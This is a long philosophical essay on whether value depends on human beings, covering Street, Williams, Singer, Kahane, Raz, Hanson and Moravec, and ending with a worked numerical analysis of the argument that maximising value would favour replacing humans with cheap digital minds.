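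Critics have also complained that the dilemma proves too much. As a 2011 handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, puts it, if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for *belief*, and it seems crazy to say that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street accepts that the argument extends to belief, but readers who can't accept this have a reason to think the original argument has gone wrong somewhere.

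Pain looks like the realist's best example, and Street treats it separately. If "pain" just means the sensation that goes with cuts and burns, evolution explains why we think it bad, and the original dilemma applies. If it means a sensation that a creature takes as a reason to make it stop, the creature's own attitude is part of what makes it bad. This matches the earlier suspicion about a migraine nobody minded. A realist can still say that sensations are bad when creatures mind them, and that this is an independent truth. On this view, valuers' attitudes help explain why a sensation is bad but don't determine what counts as bad. Street's definition of realism makes this position seem less available than it is.

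So the dilemma challenges realism without refuting it. Street proposes instead that a person's reasons depend on which of her value judgements would survive if she tested them against one another and made them consistent. Natural selection shaped many of the judgements she starts with, so on this view we should expect evolved judgements and true ones to overlap.

On this view, creatures with a different evolutionary past could have different reasons without being mistaken. Street imagines people who had evolved like lions. The males would often feel that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and the females wouldn't hold it against them. If we had evolved like social insects, we might each regard our own survival as good only to the extent that it helped the community. If such creatures examined all their values carefully and kept these, no independent standard would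 make them wrong. We could still have reasons to protect the lion-like people's offspring, because our reasons depend on our own values, but we couldn't say that the lion-like people had overlooked something.

This resembles the future in which everyone approves of cruelty, and many readers will find it just as hard to accept. It also shows that the theory has little to do with human beings in particular. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes, and then living things began to value because those that valued certain things tended to survive. Her theory may not require the claim that nothing was valuable before life began. If our attitudes set the standards for our own judgements, we can judge by those standards that a crystal cave that formed before there was any life was worth having.

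The theories compare as follows:

| Theory | Must the valuer be human? | What about a world without humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | No, but it must be capable of morality | It exists for nothing unless other rational beings live in it |
| Korsgaard | No. Only rational beings make moral claims, but every animal's good counts | Things are good for its animals. If it is lifeless, nothing is good |
| Perry | No, any creature that takes an interest will do | Things have value if its animals, or perhaps people elsewhere, take an interest in them |
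| Lewis, "we" fixed | Not by definition, but "we" are in fact human | It is as good as we would find it under ideal conditions |
| Lewis, "we" varying | Not by definition, but the valuer must be able to reflect on its desires | Nothing is good or bad unless other reflective valuers live there |
| Callicott | No, since vertebrates also value things | Its animals can give things value, and people can value it from outside |
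| Street | No | Its creatures have whatever values their own history gave them, and we can judge it by ours |

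## Whether the human point of view is a prejudice

People can judge a world without humans by the values they hold now, as Lewis's fixed reading and Street's theory both allow. But they still judge as humans, and they tend to put human beings first. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this preference in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), a lecture published after his death. He argued that people may favour human beings simply for being human, without first showing that humans are better than anything else.

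### Williams's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no cosmic point of view, meaning a standpoint that belongs to the universe itself.
2. So human beings are neither important nor unimportant from that point of view.
3. Things are important only from someone's point of view, and at present ours is the only one from which human activities can have or lack importance.
4. From our point of view, human beings matter more than other creatures.
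5. So when we favour humans we aren't claiming that they have absolute importance, and our concern for them needs no licence from outside human life.

Williams regards the cosmic point of view as a leftover from religion. Christians believed that God took a special interest in human beings. Even Luther, who thought them wretched, held that their wretchedness mattered to the scheme of things. If nobody has that cosmic point of view, nobody can judge humanity from it, favorably or unfavorably. Bertrand Russell wrote as if the shortness of human life and the size of the universe showed that people count for very little. Williams replies that Russell confuses failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test.

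Step 3 is less secure. Williams has in mind a point of view from which someone can form judgements and discuss them, and on Earth only humans seem to have one. That makes humans the only judges of importance here, but things can still be important to other creatures. Farming, for example, makes an enormous difference to a pig, even though the pig has no opinion about it.

The argument shows that people can favour humans without believing in absolute importance. A mother who puts her daughter first doesn't suppose that her daughter matters more in any absolute sense. But people who object to favouring humans don't need to believe in absolute importance either. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of critical teaching notes, observes that "humans are not more important" is also a judgement people make from a human point of view. So Williams still has to answer critics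 who ask for a reason to favour humans.

### The charge of speciesism

The best known of these critics is the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer (1989) begins *All Animals Are Equal* with the campaigns for racial and sexual equality. He thinks that another prejudice remains, although some people thought, when women began their campaign, that it would be the last one needed. This prejudice is speciesism, a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer again argues that people ignore or discount the interests of sentient animals merely because the animals aren't human, and that this bias resembles those behind racism and sexism in important respects.

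Singer proposes instead the principle of equal consideration of interests, which counts similar interests equally, whoever has them. This doesn't require anyone to treat pigs and people alike. A typical person has plans for years ahead, so Singer can agree that killing her is usually worse than killing a pig. But if a pig and a child suffer similar pains, he thinks the pig's species is no reason to count its pain for less.

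Williams answers that "it's a human being" already works as a reason. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. He thinks racists have seldom treated race this way. They either discriminated without giving a reason or, when pressed for one, made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people. People who favour humans, by contrast, say so openly, for instance when they speak of human rights, and they don't usually justify it with facts about language or technology. Williams doubts that such facts would help. Humans have literature and pigs don't, but it is hard to see how that difference bears on whether humans may eat pigs.

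The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that racists don't have to rationalise and could simply say that race is what counts. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they must work, and that he admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's imaginary racist is still a problem. A man who says "because he's white" and nothing more gives a reason of the same form as someone who says "because she's human". If only one of these reasons is acceptable, something other than their form must explain why.

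Another difference, Williams says, is that with animals the only question is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for a justification or understand one. A white man who thinks of black people this way is already prejudiced. Racism silences people who could speak for themselves, and pigs don't suffer this wrong. But babies can't ask for a justification either, and nobody infers that their pain counts for less.

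### Persons instead of humans

Singer and Savulescu hold that the morally important fact about most humans is that they are persons. Williams calls views of this kind personism. By a person, Singer means a being that can see itself as a continuing self, a definition he takes from the philosopher Michael Tooley. Personists apply this test to each individual, so an embryo isn't yet a person, someone with very advanced dementia no longer is, and an intelligent Martian would be. They don't need a trait that meets the Routleys' three conditions for setting all humans apart, because they don't expect the line between persons and other beings to match the boundary of the species. Singer also thinks that beings who aren't persons matter, since a pig can suffer whether or not it is a person. For him, personhood mainly affects how serious it is to kill a being.

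Williams asks personists why self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If their reason is that we value self-awareness, it also applies to being human, because we value human beings as such. If their reason is that a world with more self-awareness is simply better, he thinks they have gone back to believing in absolute importance and imagine that our best qualities are "being cheered on by the universe".

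The second half of this dilemma is weak. "Suffering is bad, whoever undergoes it" is a claim about suffering, and it can be true even if the universe has no point of view. The first half is stronger, but the teaching notes suggest a reply. Someone who says that a complex culture makes a life more valuable has given a reason that could also favour some animals over others, while someone who says that human life is more valuable because it is human has only repeated the claim. But a criterion can be general and still be wrong, as height would be if someone used it to rank the value of lives.

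Savulescu also thinks that Williams has the wrong theory of reasons. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at doing it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. Savulescu objects that parents who happened not to care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau answers that Williams counts loyalties and emotional dispositions among a person's motives, and lets imagination and reflection change them, so an indifferent parent may well have a reason she hasn't noticed. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because on Williams's view a parent whom no amount of reflection could move would still have no reason to care. Grau's better reply is that even if some reasons hold regardless of anyone's motives, they could include reasons to care about human beings, so a different theory of reasons wouldn't settle the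 dispute about speciesism.

One can test personism by changing who is in the burning building, as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, do:

| Who is in the fire | What they conclude |
|---|---|
| Several permanently unconscious humans | The case for sending every available resource is far weaker |
| A permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien who is a person, when there is time to save only one | One must save the alien |
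| A human person and an alien person, when there is time to save only one | One may plausibly choose the human |

They infer that personhood matters most, and that being human may add a little. But a permanently unconscious patient gains nothing from rescue, so the first two cases don't distinguish lacking personhood from having nothing to lose. A better test would be a child with a severe cognitive disability who will never think of herself as a continuing self, but who enjoys music and is frightened of fire. If people would save her before a dog with similar capacities, being human seems to matter. Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) defends a view of this sort, holding that being human is ethically relevant and that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as anyone else.

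Grau adds the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse is not a person and feels nothing. Jeff McMahan, a critic of Williams, asks whether such practices give us reason to doubt personism or personism gives us reason to doubt the practices. That is a fair question, but it also applies to Savulescu, who cites the practice of disconnecting feeding tubes as evidence that people don't really value human life as such.

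### What kind of group humanity is

Savulescu most often objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that the ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and that the silicon people would still be human in that sense.

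This answers the complaint, but it makes the boundary of humanity less definite. If the silicon people count as human because they have always lived among us as we do, aliens who settled here and lived the same way might eventually count too. Pointing out that the ordinary idea of a human being includes evaluations as well as biology doesn't help either, because racists' everyday ideas about race also included both.

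Pugh and colleagues try to explain why favouring humans might differ from favouring one's race. Perhaps it is permissible for a woman to save her brother from drowning instead of two strangers. But she couldn't justify saving one stranger instead of two by saying that he was of her own race. On one view, partiality is justified only if it rests on a relationship that is valuable for its own sake. Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans have such a relationship with one another because they share the history in which they developed their distinctive capacities. They think this relationship gives people only weak reasons to favour humans, which apply after people have met their stricter duties to persons of any species.

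Shared history can't be enough by itself, since the members of a persecuting group also share one. The argument also needs the claim that this history is worth honouring, or that human solidarity makes lives better. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that their account is only a sketch and that, if nothing like it works, favouring humans may be as indefensible as racism. They at least describe what a defence would need, whereas Williams thought no defence was necessary.

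### An observer who feels everything

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all suffering and responds to it equally. Williams argues that anyone who took on every creature's pain at once, even for a few seconds, would find it an unbearable nightmare and would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that our sanity depends on our inability to care equally about all suffering, and that it is a mistake to treat this inability as a bias.

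Singer and Savulescu replied that this argument works only against negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise suffering and ignore happiness. An observer who also felt the world's joys might well spare the world. Grau thinks that Williams meant his point to cover every version of utilitarianism. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child. Someone who felt all the world's suffering might find that no amount of happiness made up for it.

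Perhaps so, but this shows only that a human mind couldn't bear the observer's experience. We can make impartial comparisons without having that experience. A doctor at a train crash would probably do her job worse if she felt every passenger's injuries, and she doesn't need to feel them to see that forty injured passengers are worse than four and send the ambulances accordingly.

### Aliens who know better

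Near the end of the lecture, Williams imagines visitors from another planet who are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have been much better than us at running peaceful societies, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes such societies unstable. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices, and of as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

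Williams takes this to show that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, comparable to a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques. We rarely spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in return. He then imagines the aliens deciding that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People committed to impartial principles might have to agree, and would have to suspect that any reluctance they felt was one more prejudice. Williams says the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

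Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right, though he thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find it necessary to remove our species. Savulescu accepted that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", but said that self-interest could justify an individual in resisting. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether *impartial morality* could justify resistance.

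At least in the milder version of Williams's story, we can object to the managers without appealing to species. Suppose they were equally kind and competent human beings from a rich country who proposed to remove the cultural peculiarities of a poor one. Most of us would object that people are entitled to run their own lives. A personist can make the same objection to the managers in the story, because the humans there are persons. So the case is a problem mainly for someone who thinks that a better outcome always justifies imposing it.

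Isolating loyalty requires a case without coercion, such as a fire in which a human rescuer must choose between saving a human and saving an equally deserving alien. It seems permissible to choose the human. But presumably an alien rescuer may choose the alien for the same reason, so the permission can't rest on humans being worth more.

Williams's story therefore leaves most questions about value open. A resister can believe that human ways of life have final value that the aliens have overlooked. Or she can admit that the aliens' world would be better and still refuse to help bring it about, as people support their local football team without thinking it the best. Anyone who opposes replacement by AI out of loyalty must also choose between these positions, because only the first disputes that the replacement would be an improvement.

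### If we are alone

Guy Kahane, a co-author of the fire cases, thinks that Williams dismissed the cosmic point of view too quickly. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) takes it to be a way of judging things that considers everything in the universe. Since this concerns how much one considers rather than where value comes from, even someone who thinks that all value has its source in human attitudes can judge from this point of view. Williams could accept that much, since it doesn't require the universe to take an interest in anyone.

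Kahane also separates significance from value. A stain on a suit is a bad thing, but it deserves no attention from someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident. To be significant, a thing must have or bring about enough value to merit attention, given everything else in view. Its significance can therefore fall while its value stays the same.

The size of the universe has little to do with our significance. If only one person is in agony, she is as significant in a vast hall as in a closet. She loses significance only if the hall is full of other sufferers. The observable universe contains about 300 sextillion stars, but as far as anyone knows, nothing beyond Earth can feel or think. Kahane argues that human beings have value and that, if we are alone, nothing else in the universe does, so if we are alone, we are immensely significant. If value is objective, this significance doesn't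 depend on anyone's attitudes, but the argument doesn't require objective value.

As Kahane recognises, the argument has to be adjusted because humans aren't the only sentient beings on Earth. To give humans a special place, he adds that intelligence brings a distinctive and superior kind of value, or at least a much greater capacity for well-being. Most people believe this, but Williams said we could claim it only from our own point of view. Without that claim, sentient life on Earth is what matters so much, and humans are important partly because they can protect or destroy it.

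Human significance then varies with what else there is:

| What else exists | What follows for humanity |
|---|---|
| No sentient life beyond Earth | Humans are immensely significant, if they have more value than other animals |
| A great many other civilisations | Human significance is massively diluted, and it makes little difference to the whole whether humanity survives |
| Trillions of canyons and mountains with value of their own | Their combined value could swamp ours, unless no amount of it can outweigh the value of sentient or rational beings |
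| A God of infinite value | Humans are negligible by comparison |

Kahane offers two ways to avoid the third result, without choosing between them. Either canyons have value only as objects of contemplation, or their value ranks below that of any sentient or rational being. In a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, he also rejects the view that we must have large effects on the cosmos to be important in it. An exploding star has enormous effects, but if nobody is near it, those effects may make no difference to value.

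He suggests that being alone would raise our value as well as our significance, because rare things can be worth more. A broken antique statue, for example, is worth more when few others survive. The claim about value is harder to accept, because it implies that if astronomers discovered a billion inhabited planets tomorrow, every person on Earth would be worth less than today, although nothing about them had changed. The loss of significance is less troubling, because it only means we would make up a smaller share of what matters. A nurse with forty patients can give each one less time than a nurse with one patient can, but each patient's pain is just as bad.

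On Williams's view, human beings would be just as important to us if the universe were full of other intelligent life. Kahane thinks that if we are alone, it matters greatly that beings like us exist, but not especially that they are *human*, since others as good or better could have evolved instead. Now that we exist, we would be hard to replace if life is rare, but our significance would still depend on there being nothing else to take our place.

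### Caring about other creatures from a human standpoint

Someone who takes a human standpoint can still care about things other than humans. Williams's view gives humans priority without making them the only bearers of value. He thought that people have reasons to extend their sympathies to animals, and noted that the dictionary defines "humane" partly as showing compassion towards them. He also said that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

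The human standpoint doesn't establish that priority either. In step 4 of his argument, he reports that humans matter more to us, and this could change, as people's attitudes to foreigners often have.

Even if people are entitled to put humans first, they needn't believe that a pig's pain is less bad than similar pain in a human. A father who rescues his own daughter from a river before another child can think that both deaths would be equally terrible. Being permitted to rescue her first also doesn't entitle him to push the other child in for her benefit. Much of what people do to pigs is closer to harming one child for another's benefit than to choosing which child to rescue first.

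## Whether culture has value apart from the people who live by it

Williams doubted that having literature could entitle humans to eat pigs. The Australian philosopher John Passmore gave culture more weight. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), he concluded that "neither man nor nature is sacred or quasi-divine" (quoted by Dagger in *Passmore, John Arthur*). He thought any special worth humans have comes from the civilisation they produce. Flew (1974), reviewing the book in *Western causes, Western cures*, praised Passmore's passion in describing a world without love, science or philosophy, "with no Venice, no Nara, no Salzburg".

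### Humans as makers

Routley and Routley objected that this account of human worth conflicts with Passmore's belief that all value is instrumental. If people are specially valuable because they make things like Venice, then Venice must be valuable for its own sake, not only because it serves people.

Making things adds to the maker's worth only if the things are worth making. If humans were the only creatures that produced a certain kind of sludge, nobody would think better of them for it. In this way, a maker's products differ from a patch of red in a painting, which can make the painting beautiful without being good itself.

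Producing civilisation is also a poor test of who matters. Babies don't produce any, and most adults never make anything like Venice. The Routleys object that the test leaves out such people and doesn't explain why everything else may be used as a mere instrument. They describe the test as the ability to produce "(human) civilization and culture". They don't say that any nonhuman passes it, but a Martian could if the word "human" were removed.

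This matters for displacement, which means replacing human beings, or what they care about, with something that somebody considers more valuable. A publisher who keeps an old printing press only for the books it prints has no reason to keep it once a better press arrives. If humans matter only as makers, another maker could replace them in the same way. Works that already exist don't need a maker, so on this view an empty Venice in good repair would still have everything its builders mattered for.

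A defender could answer that works are valuable partly because of who made them, as Lincoln's pen is valuable because of who used it. The Doge's Palace is an achievement, while a rock formation that happened to look like it would be a curiosity. But a palace built by Martians would be an achievement too, so on this account the makers need not be human.

Passmore's own list suggests a better answer. Love is something people do rather than a product they leave behind. Science and philosophy may be similar, if part of what is good about them is that people are finding things out. On this view, culture consists largely of things people do, and much of its value ends when they stop.

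### How a value begins and how it lasts

In *The Practice of Value* (2001), a set of lectures, the Oxford legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out in detail how culture depends on what people do. He argued that some values exist only if social practices sustain them, or once did. People sustain a value if they behave roughly as they would if they knew about it, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They don't have to understand what is good about it. Opera-goers, singing teachers and people who argue about recordings all sustain the excellence of opera, even if most of them would explain it badly.

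Raz's main argument is that nobody can understand what an opera is without some idea of what makes one good, for instance that words and music should add to each other's meaning. Opera began at a particular time, so it is natural to think its standards began then too. Raz asks whether it makes sense to say that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that nobody had noticed before.

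Someone might say that it was already true in the Stone Age that quartets like Haydn's *would* be good, just as it was true that a certain chess move would win if anyone ever invented chess. Raz could accept this and still point out that we can't describe what makes a quartet excellent without describing the musical practice it belongs to. The disagreement also matters little to whether quartets would keep their value after people are gone, since neither side thinks that a good quartet becomes bad when its last listener dies.

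Raz thinks a practice is necessary for such values but not sufficient, so he doesn't hold that whatever a society practises is good. The practices that create friendship also create forms of betrayal. He also doesn't think that things are good *because* people value them. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because other people think they do, but nobody supposes that lilies are beautiful because people think they are.

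The practice doesn't have to continue, either. The Greek practices that created tragedy and its forms of excellence disappeared long ago, but the excellence still exists, and people can learn about it from records, forget it and rediscover it. Once a value exists, Raz says, it "bears on everything, without restriction". So although a value needs people to bring it into existence, it can last without them.

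### A library with no readers

Suppose all human beings die and leave behind a library full of novels, scores and books on chess. On Raz's account, the novels are still good because the practices that gave rise to their kind of excellence once existed. But he thinks there isn't much point in their being good if nobody can appreciate them. He compares a novel that nobody will ever read to a good fruit that nobody eats, because the goodness of both remains unfulfilled.

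This distinction between having value and having a point makes a practical difference. Suppose the last reader has to decide whether to mend the library roof. If intelligent visitors might find the building one day, she has a reason to mend it, since they could learn the language and read the books. If nobody can ever come, she would preserve only value that nobody will realise. Moore, when he wrote *Principia Ethica*, would still have told her to mend it, if unread novels are like unseen sunsets. On Raz's view her reason is much weaker, and she could burn the novels to keep warm without much regret.

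If a machine in the library kept composing operas, some of them could be good, because the standards of opera already exist and apply to everything. But the machine could not start a new art form with new standards unless somebody took part in a practice and believed it worthwhile. If it had no beliefs about what is worthwhile, all its works would belong to kinds that people had already invented. A machine that did have such beliefs might be able to start a new art form, because Raz refers to "people, or other valuers". His theory is therefore not a form of source anthropocentrism.

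Raz also makes exceptions. The beauty of a sunset and the pleasure of a warm bath can exist without a practice, and so can the value of people and of any other valuers who are valuable in themselves. Passmore derived the special worth of people from the worth of civilisation, while Raz allows people a value that no cultural practice has to create. He does add that the whole point of being a valuer lies in appreciating and respecting what is valuable, but a reader can do that as much as a novelist can.

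### Do people value works for their own sake?

Other philosophers think that art doesn't need an audience to be valuable. In *Nonhuman Value*, a survey of theories on which things other than humans have value for their own sake, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) describe two main arguments about artworks. The first, which they trace to the philosopher Malcolm Budd, is that an artwork is an essential part of the experience of appreciating it, and so shares in the value of that experience. This argument doesn't show that the abandoned library has value, because nobody is having the experience there. The second is that colour, form and symmetry give a work its aesthetic quality. On one version of this argument, the quality doesn't depend on any observer, so an unseen painting could keep it. But then a perfect copy should be worth as much as the original, because it has the same colour, form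 and symmetry.

Owe and colleagues found no argument that *variety* among artworks has value for its own sake, although several philosophers have said that variety in nature does. People who are sorry when a language dies out, even though its speakers' grandchildren are thriving in another one, may believe something similar about variety among languages.

They also knew of no study that tested whether people value art for its own sake. Arts researchers often use "intrinsic value" for benefits to the audience, such as pleasure or wider sympathies, which philosophers would call instrumental. Five studies published the following year begin to fill this gap. In *The moral significance of prosstecting [sic] environmental and cultural objects*, Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023) asked people how wrong it would be to destroy various things. Their opening example is the Buddhas of Bamiyan, giant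 statues about 1,500 years old, whose destruction by the Taliban in 2001 caused outrage around the world.

In the first study, 98 people recruited online rated 22 things in 11 pairs. Earlier participants had tended to value one thing in each pair for its own sake, and the other was a more replaceable or useful counterpart. The pairs included a Picasso and a print of it, a 300-year-old table and a new one, an old-growth forest and a pine plantation, and a sea turtle and turtle meat. The second and third studies used the same list. In the fifth, each person read about one thing (a forest, a cricket, a gemstone or a table), and the description emphasised either qualities such as beauty and age or its usefulness and price.

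| Study | People | Average wrongness of destroying things valued for their own sake | Average for the others | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paired objects | 98 | 5.79 | 3.64 | 1.87 |
| 2. The last man destroys them | 102 | 4.64 | 3.06 | 1.23 |
| 3. Controls for price and usefulness | 109 | 5.90 | 4.26 | 1.45 |
| 5. Same object, different description | 412 | 5.69 | 4.61 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large, so the first three effects are very large. In those three studies, people thought it worse to destroy the first member of every pair.

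Usefulness doesn't explain this. In the third study, people thought the two groups had about the same economic value and that the second was slightly more useful. Among the 11 things in the first group, the more strongly people believed a thing was valuable for its own sake, the more wrong they thought it was to destroy it (standardised coefficient 0.41), while price and usefulness had no clear effect. Sentience doesn't explain it either. In the first study, the researchers asked whether each thing would suffer, whether its destruction would harm its interests, and whether this would matter to the thing itself. None of these answers made a clear difference once the model included the others.

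The best predictor in the first study was whether the destruction would matter to *other people* (coefficient 0.57, compared with 0.31 for value in its own right). Bastian and colleagues reply that a loss may matter to people because they value the thing for its own sake, as with a family ring. That is plausible, but it means these ratings can't separate concern for the ring from concern for the family.

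The second study was designed to separate them with a version of the last man case in which he destroys things just before leaving Earth for another planet. People still rated destroying the first group as worse, but the average rating fell from 5.79 to 4.64, and the gap between the groups shrank from 2.15 points to 1.58. Different people took part in the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much, though not all, of the objection to destroying a Picasso remains when no one will be left to see it.

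In the fourth study, 108 people rated 60 things, from a waterfall to a post office. The more beautiful or sacred a thing was, the more wrong people tended to think it was to destroy it, with correlations of 0.69 for beauty and 0.65 for sacredness. The correlations for age and rarity were lower, at 0.49 and 0.42. The paper's discussion also lists sentimental things, but their correlation was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

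The value the researchers call "intrinsic" is final value, and much of it seems to depend on relations to people or to other objects. A table is an antique because of its history, and a coin is rare because few others like it survive. If people prefer the Picasso to the print because Picasso painted it, then they can't be valuing it only for its colour and form.

The fifth study gives the best evidence about cause because it changed only the description, but its effect was the smallest. People who read about the thing's beauty or age thought whoever destroyed it deserved somewhat more punishment, but they weren't clearly willing to spend more time on a campaign to shame the culprit.

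### A person or a masterpiece

None of these participants had to choose between an object and a human being, so we can't infer from a rating of 5.79 for destroying treasures how they would compare that loss with a death.

If a gallery were on fire and there were time to save either a stranger or a Rembrandt, most people would presumably save the stranger, and would think badly of anyone who saved the painting instead. This is awkward for the view that people matter only as makers of civilisation, because the stranger is very unlikely to produce anything as good as the Rembrandt. The view also implies that a rescuer should save composers before other people.

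Choosing to save the stranger doesn't show that the painting has no value for its own sake. The painting may have less value than she does. Or the rescuer may owe it to her to save her, since she, unlike the painting, has a claim to his help. In that case, he should save her even if losing the painting would make the world worse.

Governments pay for museums with money that could have gone to hospitals, and some people probably die as a result. This doesn't show that anyone ranks paintings above lives, because millions of people visit museums and what they get out of the visits may justify the spending. To remove that benefit, suppose that the stranger is the last person alive and that the rescuer is a robot, which can save either her or a vault containing every masterpiece ever made. Someone who counted only the worth of the works would have to tell the robot to save the vault, even though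 nobody would ever see what is inside. On Raz's view, saving it would preserve a great deal of value with very little point.

### Selection without anyone choosing

So far, somebody has always had to decide what to keep, but culture could disappear without any such decision. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *On Evolved Values* describes how this could happen.

Hanson starts from the fact that evolution favours creatures that do whatever leaves them the most descendants in the long run. Humans mostly do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly. He thinks a simpler arrangement would work better in changing environments, with creatures knowing that they want descendants and working out how to get them. He therefore expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply value having more descendants. He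 calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

Selection acts on whole packages of physical and cultural features. In Hanson's example, someone's actions spread the colour purple. If purple doesn't help the rest of the package to reproduce, the people and habits that promote it will dwindle, and eventually purple will too, even though its initial spread can look like success. Similarly, a town that spends its money on an opera house may spread a love of Verdi for a while, but opera will lose its supporters if the town's families, schools and customs reproduce less than those of its rivals.

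Culture doesn't pass only from parents to children. Celibate religious orders, for example, have lasted for centuries by recruiting other people's children. Hanson can answer that the order and the families that supply its recruits form one package, which has to keep reproducing as a whole. But this also shows that a successful package can include things that don't help it reproduce, as long as they use few resources. Selection against a habit such as humming, which takes little time or effort, should be weak. Habits that use a lot of time and resources, as a good deal of high culture does, are more exposed to selection.

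Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop or drastically slow the changes that selection acts on. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, which he thinks would risk slow decay and would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. In a later addition, he grants that a stable situation might exist in which maximising reproduction also served other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain it for long.

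Hanson's story describes a different route to displacement from deliberate replacement. In a deliberate replacement, somebody judges a successor better than human beings and acts on that judgement, so a good argument might change her mind. In Hanson's story, nobody has to compare anything or want to maximise value. Opera could decline even if every generation loved it and regretted its decline, and refuting value maximisation wouldn't prevent that. The winners would have no more claim to be better than Westeren's coronavirus has.

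### Machines as heirs

Some people find the prospect of artificial descendants encouraging. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help. He thought of them as our children, although they would inherit our culture and none of our genes. He expected them to become independent, as children do, while humanity gradually disappeared.

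Whether this would be inheritance depends on what the machines received. Storing the works is not enough, because the abandoned library does that. Nor is it enough that someone could in principle understand them. Egyptian inscriptions survived for well over a thousand years when nobody could read them or was carrying on the culture that produced them. When scholars learned to read them in the nineteenth century, they recovered much of what the inscriptions said but did not take up that culture's practices, such as the worship of Osiris.

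Raz's account of practices suggests that, to be heirs to our culture, the machines would also have to do some of the things that people do with novels and quartets, such as performing them, arguing about them and writing new ones, and do them because they thought it worthwhile. Keeping our novels only because human customers paid for them would not be enough. The machines wouldn't have to keep everything or agree with us about what is best. Human children don't do that either, and few people think that a culture has died because the young don't enjoy their grandparents' favourite poets.

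Hanson's argument also challenges Moravec's hope. The first machines might sincerely love Haydn because people had trained them to. But if machines that ignored his quartets made more copies of themselves, that love would become rarer with each generation. Human descendants face the same pressure, so this isn't a reason to trust biological children more than artificial ones, unless machines would reproduce faster and vary more.

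Successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to succeed humanity. Even if AI successfully inherited human culture, that would settle only the worry about culture, and successionists would still have to address the people who would be gone. A daughter may inherit her mother's books, jokes and opinions, and even improve on some of them, but her mother's death is still a loss.

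## How maximising value could displace human beings

A value maximiser can agree that the mother's death is a loss, and then ask whether anything gained in exchange is worth more. The reasoning is the same when what disappears is the whole human species. The argument has four premises:

1. Something nonhuman can have final value.
2. The more value an outcome contains in total, the better it is.
3. People ought to bring about the best outcome they can.
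4. For the same resources, something nonhuman yields more value than human beings do.

If all four claims are true and resources are limited, human beings ought to be replaced. Accepting the argument doesn't require disliking people or thinking that human lives are bad. Someone who thought that forests had enough final value per acre would have the same reason to clear away towns and plant trees. Most recent versions of the argument concern digital minds, meaning conscious computer systems, because engineers might one day make them cheaply and in enormous numbers.

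### A hundred people or a thousand other minds

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources. A human life uses 10 of them and yields 50 units of value, while another kind of mind uses 1 and yields 20.

| How the resources are divided | Humans | Other minds | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Half each | 50 | 500 | 12,500 |
| One human left | 1 | 990 | 19,850 |
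| Everything to the other minds | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, each human life is worth two and a half times as much as the life of each other mind. But ten of the other minds can live on what one person needs, and together they have a value of 200, compared with 50 for the person. Maximising value therefore favours replacing humans with minds that need not be superior to them, as long as those minds need few enough resources.

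If x units go to humans, the total is 5x + 20(1,000 − x), which equals 20,000 − 15x. Every unit that humans keep lowers the total by 15, so the best value of x is zero. The other minds would still get everything if they yielded only 5.01 per unit and humans yielded 5. And a maximiser can't accept a total of 19,850 to keep one person alive, even though that is more than 99 per cent of the maximum.

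All this assumes that the total is linear, so that a kind's thousandth unit of resources yields as much value as its first. If returns diminish instead, the total might be 5√x + 20√y, where x is what humans get, y is what the other minds get, and x + y = 1,000. The total is largest when moving a little more to either side gains nothing, which happens when 5/√x = 20/√y. Then y is 16 times x, and humans keep 1,000/17, or about 59 units. They keep some because their first few units add more value than the other minds' last few. If the other minds have everything, taking ten units from them lowers the total by about 3, while using those units for the first human life adds about 16.

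This does little to protect humans, since 59 units support only five people and there could have been a hundred. The human share also shrinks quickly as the other minds become more productive. If they were 40 times as productive as humans instead of 4 times, the formula would leave humans less than one unit, when a single person needs ten.

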